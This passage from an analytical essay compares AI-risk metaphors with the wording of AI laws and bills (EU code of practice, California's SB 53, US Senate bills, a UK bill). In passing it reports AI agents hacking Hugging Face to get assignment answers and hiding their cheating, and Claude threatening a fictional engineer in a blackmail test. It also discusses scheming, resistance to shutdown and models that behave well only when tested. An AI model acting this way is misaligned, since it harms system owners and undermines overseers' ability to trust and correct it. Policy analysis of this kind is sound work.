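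Random assignment would separate the two explanations. Researchers could record the opinions of legislators or their staff, then give each person one of three briefings at random. One would explain misspecified objectives through King Midas, another would explain them literally, and the third would cover an unrelated topic. Afterwards, everyone would say which policies they support and answer questions that test understanding, such as whether a better instruction would have fixed the agent that ran to the coin's old location. Because the briefings would be assigned at random, earlier opinions couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

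The experiment would also need a check that it could detect an effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has one. Its participants answered questions about AI, read a packet that described a system in either human-like or plain language, and answered again. To test whether a single reading session could shift anyone's views, the study had another group read "Doomsday" articles about severe, large-scale risks. Without such a group, a finding of no effect could mean either that the wording doesn't matter or that reading one packet can't change anyone's views.

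The main obstacle to testing metaphors on Congress is its small size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2,600 people in two equal groups, and Congress has 541 members. Recording people's opinions beforehand could roughly halve the number needed if their first and second answers were closely related, but that would still be more than twice the size of Congress. Effects on beliefs seem to be larger. For an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, about 370 people would be enough, so it is much more practical to test whether the Midas metaphor helps legislators understand the problem than whether it changes their votes.

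There are enough state legislators for either test, but it is hard to get them to respond. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of partisanship in AI policy, used survey data from 129 state legislators in 44 states, under 2% of the national total. Legislative staff might be easier to recruit, and they often write the questions that members ask.

A campaign group could run a version of this without a survey. If ControlAI listed parliamentarians willing to meet and randomly chose whom to brief first, researchers could compare the speeches of members it had briefed with those of members still waiting. The difference would probably understate the effect, because members talk to one another and some of those waiting would hear the metaphors anyway.

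### Does human-like language exaggerate what AI is?

Some critics object to the ordinary words used to describe AI as well as to the stories told about it. Making Science Public describes work by Olivia Guest and others, who argue that words such as "learn", "reason" and "hallucinate" distort how people see machines, "humanising them while dehumanising us". These words can also protect companies, because saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" makes its false answers seem like its own mishap rather than a defect in the product.

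Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch make a similar point about radiology. They argue that calling a hospital's software an "assistant" or "ally" can shift responsibility away from the radiologist who should bear it, while calling it a "tool" does not. A legislator might worry about the same shift when a company reports that its agent "went rogue".

Maas adds that policymakers may be especially prone to this. He cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by its similarity to human performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. Krafft and colleagues suggest that definitions based on human performance might direct policy towards future threats. That would be a bias only if those threats were unreal or less urgent than present ones, which the two sides dispute.

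Alignment researchers can reply that they use "goal" to predict behaviour, without implying anything about feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We treat a chess computer as wanting to win, for example, because that is the easiest way to predict its next move. Similarly, if we say the agent in the coin experiment had learned to reach a location, we can predict what it will do when somebody moves the coin. A list of its parameters would describe the agent more literally but would give us almost no help in making that prediction.

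This reply is good only when the human-like description predicts something new. "Claude wants to survive" does rather poorly, because it doesn't predict the results of Kutasov and colleagues' training experiments. "It continued a familiar plot" is also a metaphor, but it predicts them better.

The word "tool" can mislead in the other direction. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legislator who thought only of tools would have looked for the person who had directed OpenAI's agents to do it. The company can still be responsible in such a case. Owners have long been liable for damage their animals do, even though animals are not tools.

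Human-like language doesn't always make AI sound more dangerous. In Cheng and colleagues' data, human-likeness and warmth were among the best predictors of trust in AI. "Friend" and "schemer" both describe a system as a person, but a legislator who pictures a friend is less likely to ask what the system learned in training.

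## From metaphor to legal text

A US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", for instance by hiding its abilities. Somebody could apply that definition without picturing a schemer. Drafters usually define metaphors in literal terms like this, because a court has to be able to decide whether a clause applies.

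King Midas, the gorillas, the paperclip maximizer and the runaway train do not appear in that bill, the Bletchley Declaration, the EU's code of practice for AI developers or California's law on advanced AI. More vivid comparisons do appear in a European resolution and another American bill, but only in the opening passages, which give reasons and impose no obligations.

### Frankenstein and a demon

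On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted 451 to 138 to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a directive on robots, according to Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, and says that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines".

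The recital states no lesson from these stories, though the Golem could have supplied one. In a popular version, a rabbi makes a clay man to protect the Jews of Prague and switches him off every Sabbath by taking a charm out of his mouth. One week the rabbi forgets, and the Golem runs wild until the rabbi removes the charm. The story describes a temporary loss of control that ends because the off switch still works. Frankenstein's creature is less useful, because he turns violent after his maker abandons him, which suggests that the remedy is kindness.

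The Greek member Eleftherios Synadinos proposed an amendment to this recital, according to the European Parliament's list of committee amendments, but the adopted text contains all four names. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a legal commentary, joked that it was unclear whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislator.

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, also from fiction, had more influence on the reasoning. They forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. The resolution treats these laws as addressed to designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". This problem is similar to the difficulty of wording a safe wish. The conclusion is sensible, because if nobody can write "do no harm" in a form that a machine will follow as intended, the law has to put duties on people.

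The resolution considers it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". It doesn't explain how, although the annex includes a model licence for designers that recommends kill switches. Most of the rest concerns liability, registration and research. The resolution also recommends a "black box" for advanced robots, meaning a recorder like an aircraft's. AI researchers use the same phrase to mean nearly the opposite, a model whose reasoning nobody can see.

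The resolution had no legal force. The Commission never proposed the directive on robots, and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not repeat the resolution's references to monsters.

The American example is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a moratorium on new data centres, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its Commerce Committee on 25 March. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's findings quote Elon Musk's remark that AI developers are "summoning the demon" and a question from a 2023 open letter about whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Unlike the paperclip maximizer, a demon wishes people harm, but Musk was mostly describing a summoner who is wrongly confident that he can control the demon. The binding part of the bill stops construction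 until Congress passes protections against AI, and it could have been worded the same way if Sanders had been worried only about jobs.

### A phrase from Bletchley

In a video address to the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, King Charles said the rise of AI was as significant as the splitting of the atom or the harnessing of fire. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed to at the summit, warns of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", without using either comparison.

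That phrase covers both a misspecified objective and a learned goal, since either can lead a system to do something people didn't intend. It doesn't specify which people, and a model that helps a terrorist is aligned with one human's intent. This is presumably why the declaration, which is non-binding, lists misuse separately.

The phrase has nevertheless had a more visible influence on law than any of the metaphors. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats it almost word for word in recital 110 and attributes it to "international approaches". Readers can confirm the borrowing by comparing the two documents, which is seldom possible with a metaphor.

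The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more precise. Companies that sign it agree to assess four kinds of risk from their most advanced models. Three are largely about misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code names misalignment, deception, power-seeking and "resistance to goal modification" as possible sources.

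Bostrom gave his paperclip maximizer that last trait in 2003. But the code's wording is poor evidence that the story influenced EU policy. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to the US Senate in 2023, was one of the experts who led the drafting, and he could have explained alignment to the other drafters without a metaphor.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act duties underlying the code bind all five companies, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

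Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, which is misuse; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

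That last clause compares a machine to a person, and it is in the binding part of the law. The comparison lets California use crimes that courts already understand, but murder and extortion depend on what the offender intended, and nobody has settled how to establish what a model intended. Claude's threat to the fictional engineer would probably look like extortion if a human had made it.

Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". So a company needn't report a blackmail test like Anthropic's, and the reporting rule gives it no reason to avoid running one.

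### One bill beside its sponsors' speeches

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill is useful for comparing speech with legal text because they had led the Senate hearings on AI since May 2023, and much of what witnesses told them is on the record.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Developers that refused could not release their systems and would be fined at least $1 million a day. Release would depend only on taking part, so a developer could release a system that had failed every test. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress.

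The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had told Russell about Spotify in 2023, joined as a cosponsor in March. The bill had not reached floor debate by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

The table sets some of the bill's wording beside the closest earlier statements from the hearings.

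| Words in the bill | Problem | Closest earlier statement | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pursues goals that are different from those intended" | Misspecified objectives and learned goals | Russell on King Midas, July 2023 | Same idea, different words |
| "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | Resistance to shutdown | Blumenthal on a device "programmed to resist any turning off", July 2023 | A sponsor had raised it himself |
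| "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" | Learned goals that testers miss | Saunders on systems that hide misbehaviour until deployment, September 2024 | Told to the sponsors' own subcommittee |
| "weaponization by a foreign adversary" | Misuse | Many witnesses and senators | Too common to trace |
| "standardized and classified testing" | Measuring all of these | Beall's request for a classified programme, June 2025 | Close, but he was addressing the House |
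| "erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | Harm from companies or governments | Hawley on corporate power and low pay, July 2023 | A sponsor's long-standing concern |

Blumenthal's understanding seems the easiest to trace. His wording in 2023 implied deliberate programming, but his bill's shutdown clause is more accurate because it covers resistance whatever the cause. Either he or whoever drafted the bill understood the resistance better by 2025, though the text can't show which, or where the improvement came from.

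"Scheming" is harder to trace. Alignment researchers had used the term since at least 2023, and OpenAI published tests for it 12 days before the bill appeared. A Senate aide could have met it in a paper, in a newspaper or in conversation with a campaigner. Saunders had described the behaviour to the subcommittee a year earlier, so the idea was available to the sponsors well before OpenAI's tests.

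The choice of the Department of Energy fits Blumenthal's remark that AI made him think of nuclear bombs, because the department maintains America's nuclear weapons. But it also owns some of the world's fastest computers and employs thousands of scientists with security clearances, and a drafter might have chosen it for those reasons alone.

The bill also omits proposals its sponsors had supported. It would measure whether systems resist shutdown but wouldn't require developers to build the "safety brakes" that Blumenthal favoured in 2023, and it doesn't include the right to sue that Hawley wanted. The sponsors may have dropped these ideas to win support or saved them for other bills, so an omission is poor evidence that a metaphor had no effect.

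The bill's definition of AI works against its other definitions. It describes AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", wording close to a definition already in US law from 2020. This fits the metaphor of King Midas, who chose his own wish, but not a system that acquired its goal in training. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used the same phrase in its 2019 definition but changed it in 2023 to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU's AI Act uses the newer version. A company could argue that a model with a learned goal falls outside the American definition. A court would probably reject this, since people did choose the training objective, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by copying the newer wording.

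### The ban and its precursors

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much stronger bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They introduced it on 23 September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules. It has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

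Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff don't just ease up on the gas: "You hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Braking fits the bill's pause, which covers systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train and ends once the new department has its staff and rules. The permanent ban is more like closing the road. The metaphor also leaves out other countries, though the bill tells the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some in the industry objected to an American pause without such an agreement.

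The definition of superintelligence seems to come from another bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, defines it first as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Hawley and Blumenthal had used the same words, apart from a comma, a year earlier. Either one office copied the other or both copied a common source.

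The words have very different consequences in the two bills. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts a system as superintelligent only if it meets three conditions at once, and then calls only for studies and advice. Under the Sanders bill, some violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Its summary likens the penalties to those for nuclear weapons, so the nuclear precedent may have influenced how severe they are. For most comparisons, there is less evidence of such influence.

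The definition became narrower during September. The summary covers systems that match or exceed people across "a broad range" of tasks, while Stan describes the introduced bill as covering systems that beat people at most tasks. Gary Marcus (2026) had objected on the day of the announcement, arguing in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. He was open to a long pause and supported an AI agency, as he had in the Senate in 2023. The sponsors kept the permanent ban, so if they changed the definition because of critics, they didn't accept his main point.

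A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The introduced version also includes humanity's destruction. This definition expresses the gorilla problem without the metaphor, because it concerns what a system could do to people rather than its goals.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Whether or not the drafters intended it, the word "precursor" implies a comparison with the precursor chemicals controlled by chemical weapons treaties. One of these, thiodiglycol, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink, and factories may use it for peaceful purposes if they declare large amounts. Abilities such as persuasion and programming also have both good and bad uses, but inspectors can't weigh them as they would a chemical.

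Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the precursor clause would outlaw the leading models already in use. The bill lists six traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Reason points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do both. The penalties would also apply to people who were merely reckless.

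The text strongly supports the objection. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue over whether that "greatly" accelerates the work. They could also argue that "automate" means doing all of the research rather than some of it, which would be a much higher bar. But someone facing prison would want the definition to settle these questions.

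According to Roll Call, Casar had told reporters on 23 September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs". This reassures people who use small or specialised systems but doesn't address Reason's complaint, which concerns the leading models. When an interviewer asked in November how a ban on self-improving AI would work, Casar pointed to the same bill, though he also favoured a "skinny bill" on that danger alone.

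The sponsors could answer more directly that they meant to cover today's most capable models. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked the company to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. The bill's list of precursors includes both hacking and the ability to deceive people. The July break-in therefore matches the bill's clauses more closely than anything in the cliff metaphor does, although the sponsors might have listed hacking even if the break-in had not happened.

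### A rogue power

In the same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that private members' bills very rarely become law. Sobel called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". He said it would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool.

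Sam Altman told senators in 2023 to think of GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature. Sobel made the opposite claim about a future system, and so does an American bill. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* says the bill concerns the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, not AI as a tool in human hands. This is a simple way to distinguish misalignment from misuse. Unfortunately, the same page also presents AI becoming "self-aware" as a concern, though a system can have bad objectives without being self-aware.

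Sobel's bill covers AI that can seriously damage the country's security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Its operative text doesn't describe AI as a creature or a rogue. The quoted wording could also describe a hostile army, so the speech and the bill both present the danger as the state losing authority over its own territory. ControlAI may have supplied both the speech and the bill, but Sobel could also have taken the image in the speech from the bill.

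Sobel's rogue power obeys no one, while the bill's definition would also cover a system that followed a foreign government's orders perfectly. The bill therefore addresses misuse and loss of control together. That is reasonable for a national security law, but a reader couldn't learn from it that an AI system might acquire a goal nobody gave it. The bill also requires ministers to seek a worldwide ban, which is meant to address the AI race.

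"We need to take back control," Sobel added, echoing the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the EU. The phrase implies that control has already been lost, but Sobel himself describes superintelligence as something still to be prevented.

### Two tests of the drafting

Applying these definitions to two imaginary systems reveals most of the differences between them. The first system is a leading AI model that has learned to please its testers. It has behaved perfectly so far, but would pursue something else if nobody were checking. The second is a council's complaints software, which closes complaints about potholes that nobody has filled.

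| Text | The model that has not yet misbehaved | The complaints software |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Covered, since signatories must assess the risk before release | Not covered, because it is too small |
| SB 53 | The developer must publish how it manages such risks, but has no incident to report | Not covered, because it is too small |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Must undergo testing because of its size | Fits the definition of loss of control, but no duty follows |
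| Sanders-Casar bill | Banned if it has a listed ability, whatever its goals | Possibly covered, if closing false complaints counts as deceiving people |
| Sobel's bill | Banned if it could seriously damage national security | Not covered |

The two bans deal with the quiet model most firmly because they depend on what a system can do. They would also ban a perfectly aligned model with the same abilities. Supporters could fairly reply that nobody can yet tell the two models apart, so banning both is the cautious choice. The drawback is that a developer who solved the alignment problem would still be breaking the law.

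Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that "pursues" unintended goals, so its wording also covers the quiet model. But a tester would have to find the goal before it affected the model's behaviour. The bill calls for "blind model evaluations". In ordinary testing, "blind" means that the assessors don't know whose product they have, which prevents favouritism but doesn't address a model that recognises the test. The drafters could have asked separately for tests that a model can't distinguish from normal use.

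The same definition is far too broad because it also covers ordinary faults. It includes any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that gives a million answers a day and exceeds its operator's word limit once in every 1,000 answers would produce 1,000 loss-of-control scenarios daily. Congress would learn nothing from the data the Department of Energy must collect on how likely such incidents are, because the likelihood would be close to 100% for nearly every model on the market.

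A court might read the clause more narrowly. Its last item covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", and a judge could take "otherwise" to mean that the earlier items also require harm to humanity. That would exclude the long answer and the potholes, but it might also exclude the quiet model, at least until it did some harm.

The Sanders bill has a similar problem with deception. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans as one of the bill's precursor traits, and poker programs have successfully bluffed professional players since 2017. The bill describes a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a prosecutor would presumably have to argue that bluffing at poker could lead to it. Limiting the trait to deception aimed at a system's own developers or supervisors, as SB 53 does, would exclude poker programs.
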